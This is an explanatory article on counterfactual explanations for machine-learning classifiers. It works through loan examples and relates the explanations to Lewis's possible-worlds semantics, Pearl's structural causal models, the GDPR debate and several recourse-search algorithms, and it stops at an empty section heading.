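# Counterfactual explanations for black-box models and their relation to causal explanation

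## What are counterfactuals, causes and interventions?

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's input would have had to differ for its output to differ. For example, a customer who was refused a loan might be told, "If your income had been £45,000, the bank would have lent you the money." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such statements in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing how a model works. Many technical papers on how to compute them followed.

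The statement about the loan and the customer's income sounds causal because it has the same grammar as "if she had taken an aspirin, her headache would have gone", which most people would hear as a claim about what aspirin does. Whether it makes a comparable claim depends on what counterfactuals are and on whether the causes and effects lie in the bank's software or in the customer's life.

### A fixed classifier and two questions

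A classifier is a function that takes a list of features describing a case and returns a category. For a loan application, the features might include salary, bank balance and age, and the categories are grant and refuse. Engineers usually obtain the function by fitting it to past cases. Explanations are discussed after this fitting, when the classifier is fixed and the same features always yield the same decision. To the applicant, the classifier is typically a black box, a model whose workings are unavailable to her or which she does not understand. A model can be a black box to the bank's customers even if the bank's engineers know every coefficient.

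In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) describe a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank turns down her mortgage application. She asks why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan in future. They restate the first question as the counterfactual "what profile would have led to receiving the loan?" The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which they prefer to call a "contrastive explanation". The second becomes a question about which actions would have led her to such a profile, and the answer is a recourse recommendation. Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by understanding it and acting.

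Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a loan example small enough to check by hand. The classifier looks at two features and computes a score:

score = salary + 5 × balance

The bank grants the loan if the score reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in her account, so her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 too low. Her score would be exactly $225,000 if she earned $100,000 with the same balance, or had a balance of $30,000 with the same salary. Both are correct counterfactual explanations, but neither covers how she could get the money or what else in her life would change if she did.

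### Closest possible worlds

The best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. In *Causation*, David Lewis (1973) counts one world as closer to ours than another if it resembles ours more overall, weighing all the similarities and differences. "If A were true, C would be true" then holds when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C. It also holds trivially when A is impossible. As Lewis explains it, making A and C true together must take less of a departure from actuality than making A true without C. If there are closest worlds in which A is true, the rule simplifies to requiring that C be true in all of them.

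Lewis allowed for cases in which there is no closest world. For example, if money comes in arbitrarily small amounts, there is no closest world in which the applicant earned more than $75,000. For any income above $75,000, there is a smaller one that is still above $75,000, and the world in which the applicant earned that amount is closer to ours.

Counterfactual explanations also rely on closeness, but where Lewis's rule tests whether a given supposition would lead to a consequence, the search for an explanation starts with the consequence, such as an approved loan, and looks for the smallest change to the applicant's features that would bring it about. Each "world" is reduced to a list of features, and a numerical distance between lists replaces similarity.

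Most of the difficulties concern similarity, which Lewis conceded is vague. Kit Fine raised an objection in 1975, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), in which President Nixon had a button for launching a nuclear attack and never pressed it. Plausibly, if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit prevents the attack is much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war, so overall similarity gives the wrong result. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, followed by the extent of perfect factual match, then avoiding small violations. Merely approximate likeness counts for little or nothing. This ranking handles the Nixon case but fails on others. For example, if you decline a bet on a coin and it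 lands heads, it seems true that you would have won if you had bet on heads. But that judgement depends on holding fixed how the coin landed, a fact from after the point where the imagined world departs from ours.

The loan example raises the same difficulty. In the world where the applicant earns $85,000, her balance could still be $25,000, which preserves a particular fact about her, or it could be higher, which preserves the regularity that people who earn more save more. With the old balance, her score is $210,000 and the bank refuses her, but with enough extra savings it accepts her. Lewis allows trade-offs between similarity of fact and similarity of law, and a savings habit is not a law of nature, so his 1973 paper does not settle which of these worlds is closer.

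### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model, or SCM, removes that particular vagueness by requiring its author to write down what depends on what. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term. The background term is unobserved and carries whatever is particular to one individual. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary, which gives:

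salary := U₁

balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are the background terms. U₂ might cover an inheritance, a thrifty temperament, an expensive divorce, or all three, and the model does not separate them.

The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which has a direction. An ordinary equation between balance and salary could be solved for either one, but the assignment means that salary helps determine balance, not the other way around. The causal graph shows these dependencies as arrows from each direct cause to its effect. Here it has a single arrow, from salary to balance, if the background terms are left out.

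*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an SCM as having four parts: background variables, observed variables, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The distribution describes how people differ. The paper also assumes that the graph has no loops, so the background values and the functions together determine the values of the observed variables.

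An intervention, written do(X := x), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and removes every arrow that points into X. For example, do(balance := $30,000) could represent a relative paying money into the applicant's account. The balance then no longer depends on the salary, and the salary stays at $75,000 because no arrow leads from the balance back to it. Under do(salary := $85,000), the savings equation still holds, so the balance changes too.

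Observing a value is different from setting it by intervention. If we learn that an applicant has $30,000 in the bank, we should raise our estimate of her salary, because large balances tend to go with large salaries. We would have no reason to raise it if we had deposited the money ourselves.

### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts such questions into three levels and says that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one.

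Association concerns how likely one thing is given that we observe another, written P(y | x). In the loan example, an associational question is what share of past applicants who earned $85,000 got the loan. The bank can answer this from its records alone.

P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y after an intervention sets a variable to x. An example is the share of applicants who would get the loan if every applicant's salary were set to $85,000. In a simulation of their example, Karimi and colleagues draw the background term U₂ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $2,500. At a salary of $85,000, an applicant needs a balance of $28,000 to reach the threshold. 30% of salary supplies $25,500 of that, so U₂ must supply at least the remaining $2,500. A normal variable lies at least one standard deviation above its mean about 16% of the time, so about 16% of applicants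 would get the loan.

In this tiny world the records would show the same 16% among people who happen to earn $85,000, because nothing affects both salary and balance. Add age as a common cause (older people earn more and have had longer to save) and the two numbers separate. The high earners in the records would then be older on average, with larger balances than a raise alone would produce. Pearl gives the repair for a case of this shape, where a single variable Z affects both X and Y:

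P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula averages the approval rates for each age at the given salary, weighting each rate by that age's share of the whole population. Its right-hand side contains only observable frequencies. But the formula is correct only if age is the sole common cause of salary and approval, and Pearl points out that for this graph no data could confirm or refute that assumption.

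The third level is counterfactual. The expression P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Pearl's example is what Joe would earn had he finished college, given his actual salary and his two years there. In the loan case, the question is whether this applicant, who earned $75,000 and did not get the loan, would have got it had she earned $85,000. Even a perfect experiment does not answer such questions in general, because an experimenter who has given patients a drug cannot go back and observe the same patients without it.

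Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all SCMs, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Further assumptions, such as a causal graph, can sometimes make it possible to answer these questions from lower-level data, as in the adjustment for age.

### The calculation for one applicant

The 16% figure describes applicants in general, and the refused applicant is not a random draw from them. Her present salary and balance carry information about her own background terms. A structural counterfactual uses this information. It is what an SCM implies would have happened to a given individual under an intervention, with that individual's background terms held fixed. Pearl computes it in three steps, which Karimi and colleagues apply to recourse.

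1. Abduction: infer the background terms from the facts. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, and she has $25,000, so U₂ = $2,500.
2. Action: replace the salary equation with salary := $85,000. The balance equation stays as it was.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 brings her exactly to the threshold. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the score directly and another $1.50 through savings (five times 30 cents), so the raise adds the missing $25,000.

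Another applicant on the same salary might have only $20,000 in the bank. Abduction gives him a background term of −$2,500. The same raise brings his balance to $23,000 and his score to $200,000, which is too low for a loan. The intervention and the equations are the same for both people, and only the background terms differ.

This account can handle the coin example that was a problem for Lewis's ranking. If the bet does not influence how the coin falls, intervening on the bet leaves the coin's background term unchanged, so you would have won.

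Abduction produced a single number because the background term is added in the balance equation, so we can find it by subtraction. In other models, several background values may fit the same facts. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore states the three steps in terms of probabilities. Abduction gives a distribution over background terms, given what we have observed about the person, and prediction gives a distribution over outcomes. The result is then a probability that she would have got the loan, rather than a definite answer.

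Whoever writes the equations must still judge what to hold fixed. They make this judgement openly and in advance, but it can be wrong. If the applicant would save 20 cents of each additional dollar, her balance after the raise would be $27,000 and her score $220,000, and the bank would turn her down again.

### Two causal systems

Suppose someone asks whether the bank would have lent the original applicant the money had her salary been $85,000. The answer depends on how the salary changes. If a clerk types 85,000 into the salary field of her application and runs the classifier again, the balance field still contains 25,000, the score is $210,000, and the answer is no. If her employer had paid her $85,000 all along, she would have applied with $28,000 in the bank, and the answer is yes.

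Both answers are correct, and each follows from an intervention. They disagree because the interventions take place in different causal systems. One is the model, in which features determine a decision. The features are separate inputs to the model, so changing one leaves the others alone. The other is the world, in which the features affect one another and a change in salary also changes the balance before either figure reaches the bank. The survey by Karimi and colleagues makes the same distinction between explanations, which come from interventions on the inputs of the black box, and recommendations, which come from interventions on a causal model of the world in which the person acts.

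Anyone with permission to run the model can learn how it responds to a changed input. The difficulty that Pearl describes for patients and drugs does not arise, because the classifier is a fixed function with no background term of its own, and the clerk can resubmit the same application repeatedly with one field changed. Learning how the world responds requires the SCM, which the bank's software does not contain. Karimi and colleagues note that no one can recover it from records of past applicants alone.

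The systems are connected in one direction, because the world's output is the model's input. Working out that a raise would bring the applicant to $85,000 and $28,000, and that the classifier accepts this pair, also yields a counterfactual explanation. But a counterfactual explanation does not always yield a causal one. The pair $100,000 and $25,000 explains the refusal equally well without showing what she would have to do to reach both figures.

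The applicant cares about her next application, while a structural counterfactual is about her last one. Karimi and colleagues use the same calculation for both, assuming that the laws governing her world don't change in the meantime. The bank must also keep the same classifier.

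## What did Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose?

In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. Many commentators claimed it would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed this in an article. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) then asked, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, what a company could usefully tell people about a decision, whatever the law required, without explaining how its model works.

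### A disputed right to explanation

The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only once, in Recital 71. Recitals help readers interpret the binding articles but are not binding themselves. The corresponding binding provision, Article 22(3), gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation. The European Parliament had proposed adding a right to an explanation to the binding text, but the final version left it out.

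Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as requiring a general overview, the same for every customer, which a company could put in its privacy notice. Such an overview would not tell an applicant why a bank turned her down.

Even if Recital 71 were binding, it would help few people, because the safeguards cover only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer genuinely weighed the score before refusing an applicant, the safeguards would not apply. EU law has since gone further, with Recital 171 of the EU AI Act (2024) describing a right to a clear and meaningful explanation for people adversely affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

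A stronger law would not have made the models easier to explain. Some neural networks of the time had more than ten million parameters, and Wachter and colleagues doubted that anyone could explain the logic of such a system to a layperson. Companies also had reasons not to disclose that logic, because doing so could reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help applicants game the system.

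### Three uses for an explanation

Wachter and colleagues began with the reasons a person might want a model's decision explained. She might want to understand why the model made it, to contest it, or to learn what she could change to get a better result from the same model later. They argued that she could do all three without understanding the model's internal logic.

To understand why she was refused, a loan applicant may only need to know which facts about her the decision depended on. Earlier writers on machine learning had mostly used "explanation" to mean an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the decision depended on external facts, for example that she was refused because her income was £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter and colleagues say that this gives her only part of the rationale.

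A person who contests a decision often needs to find an error in her data. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected, but the organisation does not have to tell her which records mattered, and she might have to check tens of thousands of them. With the statement about income, she knows to check her income record. If the bank recorded £30,000 but she earns £46,000, she has grounds for a challenge.

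Counterfactual explanations are less useful for challenging a bad rule. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that anyone who wants to know why a model has the rules it does has to look at how it was developed. An applicant who thinks income should count for less will learn from a counterfactual explanation that income affects the decision, but not why the bank's engineers allowed it to.

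An applicant who plans to change her circumstances also needs the model to stay the same until she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the old model for her case, or sign a contract promising the better outcome if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

They recommended that organisations give these explanations "unconditionally", meaning on request, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when a human took part in the decision or its consequences were small. This would avoid the narrow definitions in the GDPR.

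### The definition

In its general form, a counterfactual explanation reads roughly as follows:

> The system returned score p because variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …). It would have returned score p′ if V had instead taken the values (v₁′, v₂′, …) and every other variable had stayed the same.

For the mortgage applicant, V could be her balance, v₁ the $25,000 she has, and v₁′ the $30,000 she would have needed. V can also contain several variables that change together. The definition holds every other variable fixed, so it describes the clerk's edit to her form, not the raise from her employer.

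Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell held that an ideal explanation describes the closest possible world in which the score is p′. They thought that several explanations would often help a person more than the closest one alone, because the closest might name only correct facts that she cannot change, while a slightly more distant one might name something she can change.

The definition draws on the theory of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, and some have added further conditions, such as sensitivity, which requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. Someone who reads a stopped clock when it happens to be right fails this test, because she would have believed it was the same time whenever she looked.

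Wachter and colleagues use a related condition, that S would not believe p if q were false, where q is a different fact from p. S can be a classifier, p its verdict on an applicant and q something in her record. In their own example, S believes a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. S would not believe this if the man had a different star sign, so his star sign explains the belief even though it does not make anyone trustworthy.

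A counterfactual explanation can be true of a classifier even if the classifier's rules are absurd. For example, someone can correctly state how a higher income would change a loan decision without knowing whether income affects repayment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compare their procedure to Pearl's interventions, since both alter chosen variables directly, but they do not claim to know the causal structure of the world.

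### Precursors

Some early AI programs gave explanations that are easy to turn into counterfactuals. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, had a rule that a spherical organism that stains gram-negative is probably *Neisseria*. Wachter and colleagues point out that this rule is not equivalent to the counterfactual "if the organism had been gram-positive, MYCIN would not have been confident that it was *Neisseria*", because a gram-positive organism might still receive the same diagnosis on other grounds.

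Human experts had also settled the hard questions in advance, such as why those conditions matter. If a program had to judge the organism's shape from an image, the rule would not explain that judgement. A counterfactual search covers the whole process from image to diagnosis.

The closest precursor in machine learning is a set of methods for explaining how a model classifies documents, which Martens and Provost presented in *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011) and developed further in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. They define an explanation as a minimal set of words such that removing all of them from the document changes its predicted class. In one example, a web page changes from "adult" to "non-adult" if it loses the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because the first page of an adult site often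 welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

Martens and Provost wrote for managers, developers and customer-facing staff at companies that want to keep advertisements off objectionable pages. Their method explains how the model works on one case, which they distinguish from explaining how the world works. They exclude many credit-scoring systems because regulators there require every possible decision to be justifiable, often before the system goes into use, and explanations of individual cases cannot meet that requirement. Wachter and colleagues nevertheless offer counterfactual explanations to refused borrowers, for the borrowers' own use.

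Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge that Martens and Provost were also interested in changing an input to change a classifier's response. But the earlier method can only delete words, and it does not extend easily to adding words or to a continuous quantity such as income. The paper also mentions a 2014 proposal by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects. Consumers would have to guess which changes to try.

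Most other work on explanation at the time fitted a simple model, often a straight line, to a complicated one near a particular input. Wachter and colleagues use a wavy function of one variable to show how this can mislead. Suppose someone wants to lower the function's value to −10. A line fitted very close to the starting point predicts that an input of −2.5 will achieve this, but the true value there is 91.5. A line fitted over a wider range gives an input near 0.9, which is a local peak. The counterfactual search returns 2.15, where the function does reach −10. They add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because someone who wanted to know the local slope would learn nothing from the counterfactual.

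### The search

Training a neural network means looking for weights w that make its outputs match known labels. In symbols, it minimises

ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

over w, where ℓ measures the error on example xᵢ with label yᵢ, and ρ is a penalty that discourages some settings of the weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and varies the input. It looks for a new input x′ that solves

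min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, y′ is the desired score and d is a distance between inputs. The first term grows as the score gets further from y′, the second grows as x′ gets further from x, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the trained model and choose the desired score y′.
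2. Start with a random x′ and a modest λ.
3. Adjust x′ until the sum of the two terms stops falling.
4. If the score is still too far from y′, raise λ and adjust x′ again.
5. Repeat the whole process from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The repetition guards against local minima, points where every small adjustment makes the sum larger even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The other solutions found can serve as alternative explanations.

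The mortgage applicant's case shows why λ has to rise. Suppose that only her salary can change, by t thousand dollars, and that the distance is t. Her score is 25 thousand below the threshold, so the search minimises λ(t − 25)² + t, and the minimum is at t = 25 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.02, the best raise is zero. It is $20,000 with λ = 0.1, $24,500 with λ = 1, and $24,950 with λ = 10. All of these fall short of the $25,000 she needs. A bank with a strict cut-off would have to aim slightly above it, or the explanation would describe an application that the model still rejects.

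The explanation contains no weights and no description of the network, but the search that produces it uses gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell ran this search with ADAM, a standard training algorithm that follows gradients. Researchers had already used similar searches to construct adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. Computing gradients exactly requires access to the network's interior, so the model is a black box to the applicant but not to whoever computes her explanation. Later methods require less access. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, by Blanc, Koch and colleagues, for example, assumes only that the searcher can submit inputs and see the outputs.

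Several explanations together can also reveal a model's decision rule. The mortgage applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $25,000, or with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $30,000. If she knows that the rule is a weighted sum of salary and balance with a cut-off, she can work out the whole rule from these two points on its boundary. Large models with many inputs take more explanations to reconstruct, but Wachter and colleagues still make their claim about trade secrets conditional on reasonable limits to how many are given.

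### Measuring distance

The choice of d decides which of the many possible explanations a person receives. Wachter and colleagues recommend, as a sensible first choice, the Manhattan distance weighted by the median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ = medianⱼ |Xⱼ,ₖ − medianₗ(Xₗ,ₖ)|

The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes in all features. MADₖ measures how much feature k typically varies across the people in the dataset. It is the median of their distances from the feature's median. For incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $1,000,000, the median is $40,000 and the distances are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $960,000, so the MAD is $10,000. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about $386,000, almost entirely because of the millionaire.

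Dividing by the MAD makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies widely than in one that hardly varies. Without weights, the smallest change that gets the mortgage applicant to the threshold is $5,000 more in the bank, since the alternative is $25,000 more in salary. But suppose the MAD is $20,000 for salaries and $2,000 for balances. The weighted distance is then 25,000/20,000 = 1.25 for the extra salary and 5,000/2,000 = 2.5 for the extra balance, so the search would return the salary change instead. The formula fails when more than half of the people share the same value of a feature, because that feature's MAD is then zero.

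Absolute differences also tend to give sparse answers, in which only a few features change. Squared Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so one large change counts more than several small ones. Without weights, the applicant's answer would be about $960 more in salary and about $4,810 more in the bank. With the Manhattan distance, the answer is a single change of $5,000 in the balance, which is easier to put in a sentence.

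### Two demonstrations

Wachter and colleagues first demonstrated their method on data about American law students. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, to predict a student's average first-year grade. Its inputs were the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score, and race, recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students. The researchers then asked what would have to change for the network to predict a score of 0, which stands for an average student.

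They give results for five students under several distance functions. The table shows two of these students, one black with a predicted score of −0.77 and one white with a predicted score of −0.57.

| Distance and treatment of race | Black student: GPA, LSAT, race | White student: GPA, LSAT, race |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, race free to vary | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
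| Squared Euclidean, race clamped to 0 or 1 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, rescaled by standard deviation, race clamped | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 |
| Manhattan, weighted by MAD, race clamped | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

With the plain squared Euclidean distance, the search assigned meaningless values to race, such as −0.3 for one student and 0.9 for another. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell fixed this by running the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. This clamping removed the fractions, but the search then made up the difference by changing the GPA. The plain distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, although GPAs cover a much narrower range. The white student would have needed a GPA of 8.4, and one above-average student would have needed −1.6 to become average.

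Rescaling each feature by its standard deviation brought the GPAs back to plausible values, and the Manhattan distance weighted by MAD left the original GPAs unchanged. Clamping was still necessary, because without it even the weighted Manhattan distance produced race values such as 0.1 and 0.2.

The black students' explanations still changed their race after both repairs. According to the last row, the network would have predicted an average score for the black student if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. If it did not, changing race would add to the distance without bringing the predicted score any closer to 0, and the search would not have changed it.

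An explanation that leaves out race does not show that the model ignores race. The white students' final explanations never include race, yet they come from the same network. A counterfactual explanation gives one set of changes that would suffice, and other features may also influence the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommend large-scale statistical analysis for finding systematic bias. They also note that a dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

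The second demonstration used medical data on women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell asked what would have to be different for a woman to score 0.5. They used the weighted Manhattan distance and kept each variable within the range found in the training data.

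A program then turned the results into single sentences. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3, and another if hers had been 169.5. A third would have had that score if her plasma glucose concentration had been 158.3 and her insulin level 160.5. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compare these sentences to the risk factors that doctors already cite, such as a body mass index above 40. They do not give the women's original readings, so a reader cannot tell how large the changes are. Neither demonstration tests whether people who received such sentences would understand them or could use them.

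### Why there is no causal model

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variables as independent, which they call a naive assumption. They defend it partly on the grounds that people can use explanations to check records for errors. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's balance, correcting it would not change her salary, so it is reasonable to treat errors in different fields as independent.

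The weighted Manhattan distance can be read as a measure of how improbable a set of errors in the data is. If the error eₖ in each field follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails, its probability density is proportional to exp(−|eₖ|/bₖ), where bₖ sets the typical size of the error. If the errors are also independent, their densities multiply, so the density of the whole set is proportional to exp(−Σₖ|eₖ|/bₖ). The most probable set of errors that could account for a refusal is therefore the one with the smallest Σₖ|eₖ|/bₖ, which is the weighted Manhattan distance with bₖ in place of MADₖ. The substitution is imperfect because the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, and typing errors need not vary in the same proportions.

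Their other reason, which they call more important, is that accurate causal models are hard to build and interpret. A clinic that wanted one for the diabetes data would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain this to patients. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought such a model might eventually help experts, for example doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a high-risk group, but they wanted to see how much they could achieve with minimal assumptions.

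The argument about errors supports using counterfactual explanations to contest a decision, but it gives much less support to using them as advice, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concede. In their example, a person's income rises because of a change of career. They say that such unanticipated dependencies may undermine counterfactual explanations as guides to future behaviour, though not as accounts of which data influenced a past decision.

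Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reply that an explanation can cover changes to several variables, so that income and career change together. But whoever computes the explanation must then know which variables change together and by how much, and a causal model of the person's world would supply that information.

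## How is one counterfactual chosen from many?

The mortgage applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, needed either $5,000 more in her account or $25,000 more in salary. Any other combination of changes to the two that added $25,000 to her score would also have worked, so a single refusal has countless true counterfactual explanations. The bank either chooses which one to send her or uses a program that chooses by criteria its designer set.

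### The criteria and how they conflict

Designers mostly rely on six criteria, including validity, closeness, sparsity and diversity. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the changed input the desired output. It is close if the changes are small according to some distance measure, and sparse if few features change. Diversity applies when a person receives several explanations, and means that they differ from one another.

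A counterfactual is plausible if the changed profile could belong to a real person. The weakest version of this requirement in the survey by Karimi and colleagues requires only that each feature stay within its normal range. Stronger versions require the whole profile to be common in the data, or to match or resemble an actual record.

Actionability means that the person can make the change. She can add to her bank balance directly, but her credit score only changes as a result of other things she does, and her birthplace never changes. Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction.

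A plausible change need not be actionable. The survey gives the example of a Middle Eastern PhD student denied a US visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with similar records may well get visas, so changing only his birthplace gives a plausible counterfactual, but he cannot change where he was born.

The mortgage example shows how closeness and sparsity can conflict with plausibility. Suppose again that customers save 30% of their salary on average, and that balances vary around this average with a standard deviation of $2,500. Each of these profiles would just reach the threshold:

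| Salary and balance | Features changed | Total change | Balance compared with the average at that salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 and $30,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $7,500 above |
| $90,000 and $27,000 | 2 | $17,000 | equal |
| $100,000 and $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 | $5,000 below |

The first profile is the closest and changes only one feature, but its balance is three standard deviations above average. If balances follow a normal distribution, only about one in 740 customers on $75,000 has a balance that high. The second profile is typical of customers on its salary, but it requires changing both features, with more than three times as much total change.

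### Searches with guarantees

For linear models, such as the bank's weighted sum, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solve the following problem:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's features, a is a list of changes to them, A(x) is the set of changes open to her, and +1 is the favourable decision. The problem is solved as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each feature has a grid of permitted changes, such as $0, $1,000 or $2,000 more in the bank, and the solver picks one entry per feature to reach the threshold at the lowest cost. This method requires the model's coefficients, and in the paper's experiments the solver finished in under a tenth of a second.

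If no permitted combination of changes works, the solver proves it. Suppose the applicant can add at most $5,000 to her salary and $3,000 to her balance. Together these raise her score by only $20,000, so she has no recourse. A gradient search could not prove this, because it might miss a solution. The solver's proof holds only for the limits entered. If the limit on her balance were $4,000, she would have recourse.

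Ustun and colleagues used this to audit models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. They varied a training penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. This hardly affected accuracy, but under the stronger penalties some customers had no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults.

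The same program can list alternatives by finding the smallest change, ruling out that combination of features, and solving the problem again. One customer could have obtained credit with a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, or with a payment of $515 and a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one.

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) offers a guarantee for more kinds of model. Its method, MACE, translates the model, the distance and any constraints into one logical formula. A solver then either finds an input that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists.

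For the mortgage applicant, MACE might first check whether any approved profile lies within a total change of $8,000. The solver finds one. It then proves that there is none within $4,000 and finds one within $6,000, and further checks narrow the range towards $5,000. Each check after the first halves the remaining interval, so ten of them give the distance to the nearest counterfactual to within a thousandth of the starting range.

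In tests on 500 people at a time, MACE always found a counterfactual with values of the right type and range. Its counterfactuals were also closer than those of competing methods, by an average of 70% on a dataset about adults' incomes and 21% on one about criminal defendants. "Model-agnostic" here means that MACE handles decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks, but its solver still needs access to the whole model. The neural networks tested had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and the running time depends on the solver.

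The income data also show that requiring actionable changes can increase the distance to the nearest counterfactual. With a random forest and distance measured as the sum of the changes, 20% of the nearest counterfactuals altered the person's age, and many made people younger. When Karimi and colleagues prohibited changes to age, the distance for the affected people roughly doubled.

### Searches without guarantees

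Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once. Like the 2017 method, it follows gradients and rewards validity and closeness. It adds a reward for diversity, the determinant of a matrix K with entries

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

where d(cᵢ, cⱼ) is the distance between two of the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is zero if they are identical and approaches one as they move apart. Measured in thousands of dollars, the profiles ($75,000, $30,000) and ($76,000, $29,800) are 1.2 apart and earn a reward of 0.79. Replacing the second with ($100,000, $25,000) raises the distance to 30 and the reward to 0.999.

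FACE, by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020), links similar records of real people into a network, giving lower weights to links in well-populated regions. It then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to someone the model accepts. The destination is a real person's profile, and the steps along the way also resemble real customers. FACE needs only the model's decisions and a dataset, but it works poorly where the data are sparse.

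Growing Spheres, which Laugel, Lesot and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs neither gradients nor data. It generates random profiles in a region around the applicant and submits them to the model. If any receive the other decision, it shrinks the region until none do. It then searches outwards in thin layers until a profile receives the other decision. Finally, it resets features to their original values wherever this preserves the new decision, so that the answer changes fewer features. An outsider could run this search by submitting applications, but it may take many of them and does not guarantee the closest answer.

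### A comparison of 27 methods

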